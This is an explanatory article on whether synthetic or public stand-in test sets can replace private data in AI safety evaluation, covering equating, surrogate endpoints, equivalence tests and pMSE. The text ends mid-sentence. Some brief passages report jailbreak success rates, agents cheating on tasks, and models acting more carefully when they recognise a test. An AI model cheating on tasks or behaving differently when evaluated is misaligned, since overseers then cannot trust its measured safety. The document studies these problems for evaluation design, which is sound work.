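# When synthetic benchmarks can replace private data in AI safety evaluation

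## What are synthetic test sets, and why is some safety test data private?

A synthetic test set is a collection of test items produced by a statistical or language model rather than collected from people or events. AI evaluators are interested in these sets because some of the best data for testing whether a system is safe cannot be published, such as users' conversations, dangerous technical knowledge, and questions that lose their value once a developer has seen them. A private test set consists of such items when their owner withholds them from the public, and usually also from the developer of the model being tested. A stand-in is a public data set whose results people use in place of results on a private one.

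Synthetic data are an obvious candidate for that role. Statistical agencies have released them in place of confidential survey values since the late 1990s. But a score on synthetic data may differ from the score the private data would have given, and most people who rely on the synthetic data cannot check whether it does.

### The parts of a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation of a language model begins with a set of prompts or tasks. The evaluator sends them to the model, collects the responses and passes each one to a grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The grader labels every response, for instance as safe or unsafe, and the evaluator turns the labels into a single rate or score. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the prompts, $M(x_i)$ for the model's response to prompt $x_i$, and $g$ for a grader that returns 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one.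 The usual figure is then

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(x_i, M(x_i)\big).$$

This is the failure rate on these particular prompts. A stand-in test set replaces the $x_i$ with other prompts, and sometimes replaces the grader too if the answer key is private. The goal is for $r$ to change very little.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models) and found that 79% use a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only measure. They object to reading this rate as the probability of harm. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of prompt is in real use, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk. A representative sample of real user conversations shows how often each kind of request occurs, which is a good part of the appeal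 of using such conversations as test items.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes results from typical safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often a single attempt at a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards) succeeds in obtaining help with chemical weapons. In a November 2026 report, the success rate against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7%. Another test gives an AI agent ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often it cheats; the same model cheated in 8.0% of runs. Each item in an agent test like this is more than a line of text. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluators, notes that agent tests raise extra questions about the software around the model and the closed environment in which it acts. A synthetic substitute would have to reproduce that software and environment too.

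Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, distinguish a benchmark's *content* from its *design*. The content is the prompts, the answer key, the rule for matching responses to the key and the method of aggregation. The design is the property that the evaluator wants to measure and the evidence that the scores track that property. They recommend that evaluators publish the design and keep the content secret. A synthetic stand-in is an attempt to publish something in place of the secret content, alongside the design.

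### Four reasons for secrecy

Contamination is the exposure of a model or its developers to test items, or close variants of them, before the test. Language models train on much of the public internet, so a published benchmark can end up in their training data by accident. Truong and colleagues cite an early case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the competitive programming website Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test it had released in August 2024, citing leakage into training data and flaws in the tests (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Contamination could affect a safety test differently, because a developer who has seen the prompts can train a model to refuse exactly those, and the model may still answer similar ones.

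Keeping test questions secret protects them only partly, because a commercial AI model receives the full text of every question through its provider's servers, and the provider may keep a log. The SAT, the American college admission exam, also keeps its live questions confidential, but human candidates forget most of them. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep refreshing a private test set or limit how often they run models on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face recognition software on images that vendors never see, and it extended this approach in August 2026. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that runs AI models on hidden data, at first for image analysis.

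Some test data is also private to protect users and patients. Stanford publishes nearly everything in its HELM benchmark, including prompts and model outputs, but withholds some items in the medical version to comply with health data rules.

Some test data is also private because it is hazardous or classified. For example, to test whether a model can give correct help with a nerve agent, a grader needs to tell a working procedure from a wrong one, so a sufficiently detailed answer key is itself a set of instructions. Such data is often withheld to prevent contamination as well. Gray Swan withholds the items of its chemical and biological tests and gives only this second reason, that they should "stay out of training data", but the hazard is probably also a reason not to release them.

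Commercial secrecy is the fourth reason, and the clearest account of it comes from official statistics. *Applying Data Synthesis for Longitudinal Business Data across Three Countries* (Alam, Dostie and colleagues, 2020) explains why business records are harder to protect than personal ones. Some firms are so dominant in their industry or town that they are recognisable in a table without names, and identifying a firm is more profitable than identifying a person. A company that builds safety tests from its customers' prompts has a similar problem, since those prompts can contain source code or plans for an unannounced product.

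What a replacement has to do depends heavily on which of these reasons applies. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' conversations with synthetic ones and publishes the result. If the synthesis is good, no patient is exposed. But developers can now train on the new set, and within a year or so this contamination may inflate its scores as much as those of any other public benchmark. If the synthetic conversations are close variants of the private ones, publishing them also contaminates the private set.

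A synthetic test set may not address the reason the original data was private. Some evaluators generate new questions from templates during testing, so that a model never gets the same item twice. This works against memorisation, but it does not protect a patient whose details are in the template. Synthetic records can hide whose data they were based on, but neither method makes hazardous knowledge safe to publish, because a correct answer about a nerve agent is equally dangerous whether a chemist or a language model wrote the question.

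### Synthetic data in official statistics

The idea of releasing synthetic data to protect confidentiality goes back to 1993. Until then, census and survey offices that wanted to publish microdata (files with one row per person or business) had protected it by altering the real values. They swapped entries between records, capped high incomes or added random noise. *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024) traces the synthetic alternative to the statistician Donald Rubin, who suggested it in a comment on someone else's article. Rubin had earlier developed multiple imputation, which fills gaps in a survey with several plausible values drawn from a model. He proposed treating the data of everyone outside the survey as missing and filling it in the same way.

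Reiter, in *Synthetic Data*, sets out the procedure. The agency draws a new random sample of people from the population list. It fills in their answers with models that it has fitted to the real survey responses, and it repeats the exercise to release several such data sets. Since a file may have hundreds of variables, agencies commonly model them one after another:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_p) = f(x_1)\, f(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots f(x_p \mid x_1, \dots, x_{p-1}).$$

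With three variables, the agency might draw an age of 52, then an education level from the fitted distribution for 52-year-olds, then an income from the fitted distribution for 52-year-olds with that education. This produces a record for a person who does not exist. A few thousand such records should show roughly the same link between education and income as the real respondents, provided that the agency's model includes that link. Reiter points out that synthetic data don't reproduce relationships the model leaves out.

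This method is called full synthesis. Roderick Little proposed partial synthesis in the same journal issue. His *Statistical analysis of masked data* offered a general theory for analysing altered data, with simulated records as one method among many. Partial synthesis keeps the real respondents and replaces only some of their values. For example, an agency might replace only incomes above $100,000, or every value of one sensitive variable. The resulting data depend less on the model, but respondents have less protection because some true values remain in the file.

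Small choices in how synthetic data is generated can greatly affect the results, even when each option draws on real data and seems plausible. Reiter (2003) showed this with a simulation in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*. He drew 100 values from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 10, and replaced only those above 10. When the replacements came from the values above 10, the estimated mean stayed at about zero over 5,000 runs, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean 94.5% of the time. When they came from all 100 values, the estimate fell to about −2.4, and the intervals contained the true mean only 21% of the time.

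The analyst also has to know whether the agency used partial or full synthesis, because the variance formulas differ. In both cases, the analyst computes the same estimate on each of the $m$ synthetic data sets and averages the results. Let $\bar v$ be the average of the $m$ estimated sampling variances, and $b$ the variance between the $m$ estimates. The variance of the final estimate is $\bar v + b/m$ under partial synthesis. Under full synthesis, where every data set contains different people, it is $(1 + 1/m)\,b - \bar v$. Reiter applied the full-synthesis formula to the partially synthetic data of that simulation, and in every run got a negative variance, which is impossible.

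The US Federal Reserve Board adopted the idea in partial form in 1997, for sensitive dollar amounts in its Survey of Consumer Finances, although statisticians had generally thought that agencies never would. Ten years later the Census Bureau released the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which links a survey of incomes to tax and social security records and has synthetic values for nearly all of its more than 600 variables. The Census Bureau and the tax authority would accept only a synthetic public release of the bureau's database of business establishments.

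### Three kinds of public stand-in

The word "synthetic" has since spread beyond these methods. In *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026) want to reserve it for data from a model fitted to individual real records, and to call data "simulated" if the maker used only summary statistics and expert knowledge. They also count the text output of generative AI as synthetic, so it is not entirely clear how they would classify a prompt that a language model wrote from a description. People who build AI tests use the word for any item a model has produced. How much of the private data went into a test set matters more than what it is called, and public stand-ins differ widely in how much they used.

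Some synthetic test sets are generated directly from the private data. The owner fits a model to the confidential records, or shows them to a language model and asks for similar ones, then publishes the output. Such a set can reproduce patterns that nobody thought to write down, but this also creates a disclosure risk, the chance that the published set reveals something about the original records.

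Other stand-ins are written from scratch, to the same specification as the private set. The writer, usually a language model, is given the topics, format and difficulty level, but never sees a private item. Less private data can leak this way, but the stand-in loses anything the specification leaves out. A set written by people is not strictly synthetic, but it can still be used to test whether a specification is enough to reproduce a score from the private set.

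A real public data set can also serve as a proxy for a private one. For example, a company could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and a chatbot, in place of its own users' conversations. However, the people in WildChat may have wanted different things from the company's users.

Some of these cases have more evidence than others. The longest record comes from official statistics, where the synthetic data are generated from the private records. For example, *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, by Stanley and Totty, compares results from the SIPP Synthetic Beta with those from the confidential file behind it. The business data that Alam and colleagues synthesised for Canada and Germany are of the same kind. Comparisons of AI benchmarks with newly made versions mostly involve items written from scratch, while comparisons with WildChat involve a real proxy.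 Synthetic prompts that replace classified material or user conversations count as generated if the private records themselves went into the generator, and as freshly written if only a description of the records did.

### The price of keeping test data private

Synthetic substitutes are needed because private test data has drawbacks, mainly for outsiders. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, also ranks their models on undisclosed test sets under the name SEAL. Truong and colleagues observe that other researchers cannot verify the rankings, examine the questions a model failed, or confirm that no model had been exposed to the questions before. They add that the hidden tasks may resemble the training data Scale AI supplies to its clients, which would favour those clients' models. This may not be the case, but outsiders cannot check. Some evaluators publish practice prompts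 and hide the official ones, which shows outsiders the style of a test but does not let them recompute a score.

Outsiders also cannot build on a private test. Someone who suspects that a model's failures cluster in one language, or that the grader is too lenient with long answers, has to ask the test's owner to check. Common rules might make up for this, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

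Statistical agencies let approved researchers use their confidential data, but under restrictions. In Germany, a researcher who wants to use the business records of the Institute for Employment Research needs a federal ministry's approval and must work on site, where staff check all output before it leaves. Statistics Canada also keeps its business data at its headquarters, and when Alam and colleagues described the arrangement in 2020, the biggest obstacle was the cost of traveling to Ottawa.

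## What must two test sets share before one can replace the other?

How closely two test sets must agree depends on what the evaluator will do with the results. Synthetic conversations that are useless for deciding whether to release a model may still be good enough to check that the grading software works.

### Five uses of a test set

Suppose a company holds 2,000 private conversations in which users asked a chatbot about medicines, and it publishes a synthetic set in their place.

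The least demanding use is debugging the evaluation code, such as checking whether long responses get cut off and whether the grader reads answers correctly. For this, the synthetic conversations need the same format, length and languages as the private ones, but the scores need not agree. Such mistakes can greatly change the scores. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that a model's measured accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when only the rule for extracting the final answer from its responses was changed.

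Someone looking for failures also needs prompts that real users might send and a grader that applies the same standard as the private test. A dangerous answer about mixing two medicines is a real failure whoever wrote the question. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because the synthetic set may leave out the requests that cause them. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed test only for predefined, known risks. A synthetic set written to the same specification as such a benchmark will have the same gaps.

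A synthetic test set can replace a private one for ranking models only if both sets put the models in the same order. The scores can differ, as long as they differ by about the same amount for every model. For example, the ranking stays the same if every model's failure rate is 3 percentage points lower on the synthetic set. But if that difference varies by 2 points from one model to the next, the synthetic set can't reliably rank models whose failure rates on the private set are 1 point apart.

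If the company wants to estimate a failure rate, both test sets must give the same rate. The company might multiply that rate by its monthly conversations to predict how many bad answers users will get, and the prediction will be off by the same proportion as the rate. Statisticians call this kind of agreement specific utility. Two data sets can lack it even when they resemble each other closely overall, which is called high general utility.

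Deciding whether a model passes a safety threshold is usually the most demanding use of a replacement test set. If the company's limit is a 5% failure rate, an error of one percentage point doesn't change the decision for a model that fails 1% of the time, but it can reverse the decision for a model that fails 4.5% of the time. The decision also tends to concern the newest model, which wasn't included when the two sets were last compared and whose developer wants a low failure rate.

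### What exam boards require

Exam boards have had a version of this problem for over a century. In the First World War, the US Army used several forms of its Army Alpha intelligence test to prevent cheating. Its makers assigned questions to the forms at random, checked that the forms were about equally difficult and then treated the scores as interchangeable. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces equating back to this test. Equating means adjusting the scores on one form so that they can replace scores on another for any purpose. Moses gives six requirements, which build on work by the psychometricians Frederic Lord, Neil Dorans and Paul Holland:

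- Both forms measure the same construct, meaning the same ability or trait.
- Candidates take both forms under the same conditions.
- Both forms have high and equal reliability, so chance affects the scores little and to the same degree.
- It makes no difference to a candidate of any given ability which form they take (equity).
- The conversion between the forms is the same whichever group of candidates the testers use to estimate it (population invariance).
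- Converting a score to the other form and back returns the original score (symmetry).

Moses notes that real exams are unlikely to meet all of these perfectly. Testers treat them as goals.

The simplest way to compare two forms of a test is to give both to the same candidates. This is easier with AI models than with people, who get tired and learn from the first form. A model with fixed weights does neither, so an evaluator can run every model on both sets.

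Symmetry matters least here, because users of a stand-in only need to estimate the private score from the public one, which is prediction rather than equating. But a prediction often depends on the models that testers used to fit it, so the choice of models still matters.

Whether two test sets measure the same construct depends on how their prompts are written. If real users only hint at a dangerous purpose but the synthetic prompts state it openly, the synthetic set mostly measures whether a model detects obvious warning signs.

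Evaluators can only partly equalise the conditions under which models take the two test sets. They can use the same instructions, tools and scoring rules, but Moses also counts the kind of preparation candidates have had, and a developer can train on a public set but not on a secret one. A model may also recognise synthetic prompts as a test more easily than real ones, and so behave more carefully on them.

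If two test sets differ in reliability, a developer with a slightly unsafe model has a reason to choose the less reliable one. Suppose the limit on failures is 5% and the model's true failure rate is 6%. On a set of 100 items, the model passes by luck 44% of the time. On a set of 2,000 items drawn the same way, it passes about 3% of the time.

Lord claimed in 1980 that equity is impossible unless the two test forms are perfectly reliable or strictly parallel, in which case there would be little to adjust. In *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* (2019), van der Linden found a mistake in the proof but showed that the theorem holds anyway. He also showed that if the problem is relaxed slightly, any two forms measuring the same ability can be equated, whatever their length or reliability. Elsewhere he has proposed adjustments that vary with a candidate's ability, which Moses thinks probably violate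 population invariance and consistent scoring. For AI models, such adjustments would mean correcting a strong model's public score differently from a weak one's.

Population invariance is the hardest requirement for AI models to meet. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) tested 15 models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. For eight types of puzzle, the same program generated both versions with the same settings, changing only the language. Among the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, the gap between English and Korean scores ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 percentage points, within a 10-point margin set in advance.

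The benchmark also has cipher puzzles, which use Roman letters in English and the components of Korean syllables in Korean. Choi and colleagues tuned each version separately until one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached the target accuracy. It solved 51.0% of the English puzzles and 54.7% of the Korean ones. GPT-5.5 did only 1.7 points worse in Korean, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 74.3% to 5.7%. Choi and colleagues did not intend the versions to be equivalent, but the results show that two test sets can be about equally hard for one model and differ greatly in difficulty for another.

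Two papers also raise more general doubts. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that nobody can assume a benchmark measures the same thing in models fine-tuned to different degrees on different data. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) adds that it is unclear what the population of models is. An evaluator can't describe next year's models as well as an exam board can describe next year's students.

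Evaluators can at least measure how much the conversion between scores on two tests differs across groups of test-takers. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) proposes a root-mean-square measure of this difference. For AI models, the groups could be different developers' models, or models with and without safety training.

### Why correlated scores are not enough

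Medical researchers have learned to distrust a strong correlation as grounds for substituting one measure for another. They often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, because the outcome that matters to patients takes longer to observe. A common argument for replacing a private test set with a synthetic one would likewise be that models' scores on the two correlate strongly.

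The best-known failure involved drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs reduced the irregular beats, so doctors prescribed them to hundreds of thousands of patients a year. Then a trial gave 1,498 heart attack survivors one of two such drugs or a placebo. The investigators stopped it early because total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

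DeMets, Psaty and Fleming's *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* sets two requirements for a valid surrogate. The surrogate must correlate strongly with the real outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must capture its full net effect on that outcome. Irregular heartbeats correlated with death, but the drugs used to suppress them also harmed patients in a way that the heartbeat measurements missed.

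Even a perfect correlation between two measures doesn't guarantee that one can replace the other. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) gives an example in which a surrogate measure predicts patients' outcomes exactly within both the treated and the untreated group, yet comparing the groups on the surrogate gives the wrong direction for the treatment's effect on the outcome. This can happen when the treatment changes the relationship between the two measures, for instance by lowering the surrogate without changing the outcome. The main safeguard is the Prentice criterion, which requires that among patients with the same surrogate value, the distribution of outcomes doesn't depend on the treatment.

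The equivalent condition for test sets is that models with the same public score have the same expected private score, however their developers trained them. Training on the public set breaks this condition. In the hypothetical case below, models A to E are older than the public set, and model F's developer trained it on that set.

| Model | Failure rate on public set | Failure rate on private set |
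|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 5% |
| B | 6% | 7% |
| C | 9% | 10% |
| D | 12% | 14% |
| E | 15% | 17% |
| F (new) | 2% | 9% |

The five old models rank identically on both sets, and the linear correlation between their scores is 0.999. A straight line fitted to those scores predicts that F will fail 2.6% of private items, but it fails 9%. If the limit is 5%, F passes on the public set, where it is the safest of the six models, and fails on the private set, where it ranks third. Adding F only lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.83, which still looks like good agreement.

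A few hundred items from each set would be enough to reveal a gap this large, but nobody runs both sets once the public one has replaced the private one.

Medical researchers therefore also check whether treatments that change the surrogate also change the real outcome to a matching degree. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* asks for this evidence as well as a correlation between the surrogate and the real outcome in individual patients. An AI evaluator could similarly test a model on both sets before and after safety training and compare the improvements. The evaluator would need to repeat this for many kinds of training, including training on the public items.

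It can take many trials to learn how well one measure predicts another. DeMets and colleagues discuss a review of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, in which the correlation between the drugs' effects on tumour shrinkage and on survival was 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. A measure that predicts outcomes for one class of drug may also fail to do so for another. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and strokes, whereas combined hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol but increases that rate. A new training method may likewise change how results on the two test sets are related, so the evaluator may have to compare them again.

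### Why finding no difference does not show equivalence

If an evaluator runs both sets and finds no statistically significant difference, that does not show the sets are equivalent. Suppose a model fails 10 of 200 public items (5%) and 16 of 200 private ones (8%). The difference is not significant by a standard test (p = 0.22), but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points, so the private failure rate could easily be more than twice the public one.

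*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small to detect one. If evaluators treat such a result as proof of equivalence, a stand-in is more likely to pass when they collect less data. With 20 items in each set, almost any stand-in would pass.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator assumes that the two sets differ by too much, and looks for enough evidence to reject that assumption. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. Let $d$ be the private failure rate minus the public one, so that a positive $d$ means the public set overstates safety. Before the comparison, the evaluator chooses the largest acceptable difference in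 each direction, $m_U$ for overstated safety and $m_L$ for understated safety. These are the equivalence margins. The evaluator then tests two hypotheses:

$$H_1: d \le -m_L \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_2: d \ge m_U.$$

With $n_1$ public and $n_2$ private items, observed failure rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, and $\hat d = \hat p_2 - \hat p_1$, the calculation for large samples is

$$z_L = \frac{\hat d + m_L}{SE}, \qquad z_U = \frac{\hat d - m_U}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

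At the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator declares equivalence only if $z_L$ is at least 1.645 and $z_U$ is at most −1.645. It is easier to check, with the same result, whether the whole 90% confidence interval for $d$ lies between $-m_L$ and $m_U$. Drug regulators use a rule of this form for generic medicines, requiring the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average measurement to the original's to fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

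In the example with 200 items, the interval extends far beyond a margin of one point, so the evaluator can't claim either equivalence or a difference. With much more data, the evaluator may be able to claim both. If a model fails 5.0% of 100,000 public items and 5.3% of 100,000 private ones, the difference is statistically significant, but the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the sets are still equivalent within one point.

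AI developers rarely state a numerical margin in advance. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one altered to need less memory or computing power) performs as well as the original, and found no such margin in any of them.

### How many test items does a comparison need?

Suppose both sets have the same true failure rate $p$, and the evaluator wants a probability of $1-\beta$ of showing equivalence within a margin $m$ in either direction. This probability is the power of the test. Using the approximation that Lakens gives, each set needs

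$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{m^2}$$

items, where $\alpha$ is the significance level. For a failure rate of 5%, a margin of one percentage point, 90% power and $\alpha = 0.05$, both $z$ values are 1.645, which gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times (1.645 + 1.645)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 10{,}300.$$

The formula uses $\beta/2$ because the result has to fall between the two margins, and chance can push it past either one. Singh's planning formula uses the full $\beta$, which makes the required sample sizes too small. When there is no true difference, a comparison planned with his formula for 80% power has only about 60%.

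Even 10,300 is optimistic, because it is enough only if the two sets have exactly the same failure rate. If the private rate is really 5.5%, the sets are still equivalent within one point, but showing this with 90% power takes about 34,000 items in each set. The calculation also applies only to independent items, so ten rewordings of one question count for fewer than ten items.

An evaluator can use fewer items if each synthetic item corresponds to one private item. The required number of pairs then depends on how often a model passes one item in a pair and fails the other. If this happens in 4% of pairs, about 4,300 pairs are enough for the same margin and power. Synthetic items written from a general description don't pair naturally with private items.

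The company with 2,000 private conversations can't test a margin of one point at a 5% failure rate without pairing the conversations. If it also had 2,000 synthetic conversations, the smallest margin it could test with 90% power would be about 2.3 points. An unlimited number of synthetic conversations would lower that only to 1.6 points, because the 2,000 private ones are just a sample of what users ask.

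The evaluator needs far more data when failures are rare. A margin of one percentage point is a fifth of a 5% failure rate. Keeping the margin at a fifth of the rate takes about 54,000 items per set when the rate is 1%, and about 540,000 when it is 0.1%. In both cases the model fails somewhat more than 500 items per set, and how precisely the evaluator can measure the rate depends mainly on the number of failures.

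Keeping the margin at one percentage point for a failure rate of 0.1% does not solve the problem. The formula then gives a sample size of only about 220 items, and most runs of that size would contain no failures, so we would learn little about how rare failures are. A stand-in could also pass when the private failure rate was nearly 1.1%, about eleven times the public rate.

The same thing can happen inside an overall score. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time, and one failure in fifty is severe, such as recommending a fatal dose. A margin of one percentage point on the overall failure rate would allow severe failures to become many times more common. Evaluators therefore need a separate margin for severe failures, but Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm.

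### Choosing the margins

Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing margins and that researchers should consider the consequences of acting on the result. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to test. This would be dangerous in a safety evaluation, because a smaller budget would justify a looser standard. With 100 items in each set, 80% power and a 5% failure rate, the margin would be about 9 points, so model F's 7-point gap would count as acceptable.

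Conventional margins can also be too wide. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a comparison of machine-generated exam questions with existing ones that used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations on each quality criterion, because 0.1 was judged to require impractically large samples. For a 5% failure rate, 0.2 standard deviations is 4.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate.

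A better approach is to start from the decision. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 5%, and the comparison supports a margin of one percentage point for the public set making a model look safer than it is. The company can then require a failure rate below 4% on the public set, and a model that scores between 4% and 5% would have to take the private test. This works only if the margin also holds for the new model, and the case of model F shows that it may not.

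The margins for overstating and understating safety should usually differ, because the two errors have different consequences. If the public set makes a model look safer than it is, the company may release it and users may get hurt. If the public set makes it look less safe, the company may delay the release or train the model to refuse harmless questions. The second error also does harm, but the company can often correct it by running the private test, so it might accept one percentage point of overstatement and three of understatement. At a 5% failure rate with no true difference, this takes about 8,100 items in each set, rather than the 10,300 needed for a one-point margin in both directions, since chance is very unlikely to push the result past the wider margin.

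Lakens notes that researchers can also test in only one direction. An evaluator who cares only about overstated safety could drop the other margin, but then a synthetic set on which every model failed half the time would pass.

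## How do statistical agencies check synthetic data?

Statistical agencies check the general utility of synthetic data by comparing their whole distribution with that of the original data, and their specific utility by comparing the results of particular analyses. Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2018), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, recommend using the two together. An agency can test only the analyses it thinks of, and outside researchers will run others. Drechsler and Haensch add a preliminary step, which they call fit-for-purpose measures, to check whether the synthetic data look reasonable at all.

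### Plausibility checks

The simplest check is to plot each variable in the real and synthetic data. *Guidelines for Producing Useful Synthetic Data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2017) shows why this matters with records from the 1901 census of Scotland. The synthetic ages came from a model that assumed the square root of age follows a normal distribution. A few of the synthetic people were over 100, and the oldest was almost 200. The error in age also gave the synthetic population too many single people. A different transformation of age fixed the problem.

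Some errors, such as a married two-year-old, are obvious, but Drechsler and Haensch point out that it takes someone who knows an industry to judge whether a firm's change in turnover from one year to the next is plausible. They also warn against using ordinary significance tests at this stage. Those tests assume two independent samples, but an agency generates its synthetic data from the original, so the p-values are misleading.

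A synthetic file can pass all of these checks and still be useless for research. If an agency shuffled every column of a survey separately, each variable would keep its exact distribution, but income would no longer be related to education.

### Measuring general utility with a classifier

To check the relationships between variables as well, agencies often test whether a classifier can tell synthetic records from original ones. The most common measure is the propensity score mean squared error, or pMSE. The agency calculates it in four steps:

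1. Combine the $n_1$ original and $n_2$ synthetic records into one file of $N = n_1 + n_2$ records. The synthetic share is $c = n_2/N$.
2. Label each original record 0 and each synthetic record 1.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the other variables. For each record $i$, it gives a probability $\hat p_i$ that the record is synthetic, known as the propensity score.
4. Average the squared difference between these probabilities and $c$:

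$$\text{pMSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - c)^2.$$

If the classifier can't distinguish the two sources, it gives every record the probability $c$, and the pMSE is 0. If half the records are synthetic and the classifier identifies every record's source with certainty, the pMSE is 0.25.

Even a very good synthesis scores above 0, because a classifier always finds some differences that are due to chance. Snoke and colleagues worked out how large the pMSE should be when the synthesis is correct, meaning that the agency used the right model and estimated its parameters from the original data. For a logistic regression with $k$ parameters, including the intercept, the expected value is

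$$E[\text{pMSE}] = \frac{(k-1)(1-c)^2 c}{N}.$$

Suppose an agency compares 1,000 original records with 1,000 synthetic ones, using ten predictors and an intercept. Then $N = 2{,}000$, $c = 0.5$ and $k = 11$, so the expected pMSE is $10 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 / 2{,}000 = 0.000625$. If the observed pMSE is 0.005, the ratio of observed to expected is 8, and the classifier's probabilities typically differ from 50% by about 7 percentage points.

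Snoke and colleagues confirmed the formula with 1,000 simulations of ten normally distributed variables. When the synthesis was correct, the average ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.02. They also tried a synthesis that reproduced each variable but ignored the correlations between them. The ratio was 21 when the true correlations were 0.1, and 158 when they were 0.9.

### What counts as a good score?

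The ratio has no theoretical cut-off. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021), in *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*, give 1 as the target, but they don't expect to reach it with real data, since no model generates real data exactly. From experience, they suggest aiming for a ratio below 10. *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data* (2022) adds that files with ratios below 30 generally give usable results.

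These rules are hard to apply across data sets of different sizes. Snoke and colleagues say the ratio doesn't depend on sample size, but this is true only if the synthesis is correct. If the synthesis is wrong, the expected value shrinks as the files grow, while the mismatch stays about the same. In the example above, files ten times as large with the same mismatch would have a pMSE of about 0.0044 and an expected value of 0.0000625. The ratio would rise from 8 to 71, although the synthetic data would be no worse.

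The choice of classifier also matters a great deal. Snoke and colleagues synthesised data on 8,721 people from the Scottish Health Survey in three ways, one of which drew each variable independently and so destroyed every relationship between the variables. A logistic regression without interactions between variables gave this file a ratio of 1.30, barely worse than the 1.15 and 1.19 of the other two. Adding interactions between pairs of variables raised its ratio to 18.5, compared with 1.05 and 2.33 for the others.

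Decision trees can find interactions that the analyst hasn't specified, but a tree that is too large also finds many chance differences. In the extreme case, the expected pMSE is so high that the observed pMSE can't be more than twice as large, however bad the synthesis is. *Utility Evaluation* (2026), a training chapter on synthetic data, therefore recommends flexible classifiers, tested on records that were not used to train the classifier or create the synthetic data.

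A single pMSE for the whole file also doesn't show what is wrong with it. Raab and colleagues calculate the ratio for each variable and for pairs of variables. In a survey file with ten variables, body weight had a ratio of 53, and no other variable exceeded 3. The synthetic file had too many missing weights, which can happen with variables synthesised late in the sequence. The remedy was to synthesise weight earlier.

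Density ratio measures are a newer way to locate such problems. For any possible record $x$, the density ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{f_{\text{original}}(x)}{f_{\text{synthetic}}(x)},$$

where $f$ is the density of records like $x$ in each data set. If $r(x) = 3$, such records are three times as common in the original as in the synthetic data. With equal numbers of original and synthetic records, a perfect classifier would give $x$ a probability of $1/(1 + r(x))$ of being synthetic, which here is 25%. In principle the two approaches therefore use the same information. In practice, methods that estimate $r$ directly may work better. In the simulations of *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024), density ratio measures ranked different syntheses more accurately than pMSE did in larger samples.

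### Measuring specific utility with confidence intervals

For a particular analysis, agencies often compare the confidence intervals from the two data sets. Let the interval from the original data run from $l_o$ to $u_o$, and the interval from the synthetic data from $l_s$ to $u_s$. Let $w$ be the lower of the two upper limits minus the higher of the two lower limits, which is the length that the intervals share. The confidence interval overlap is

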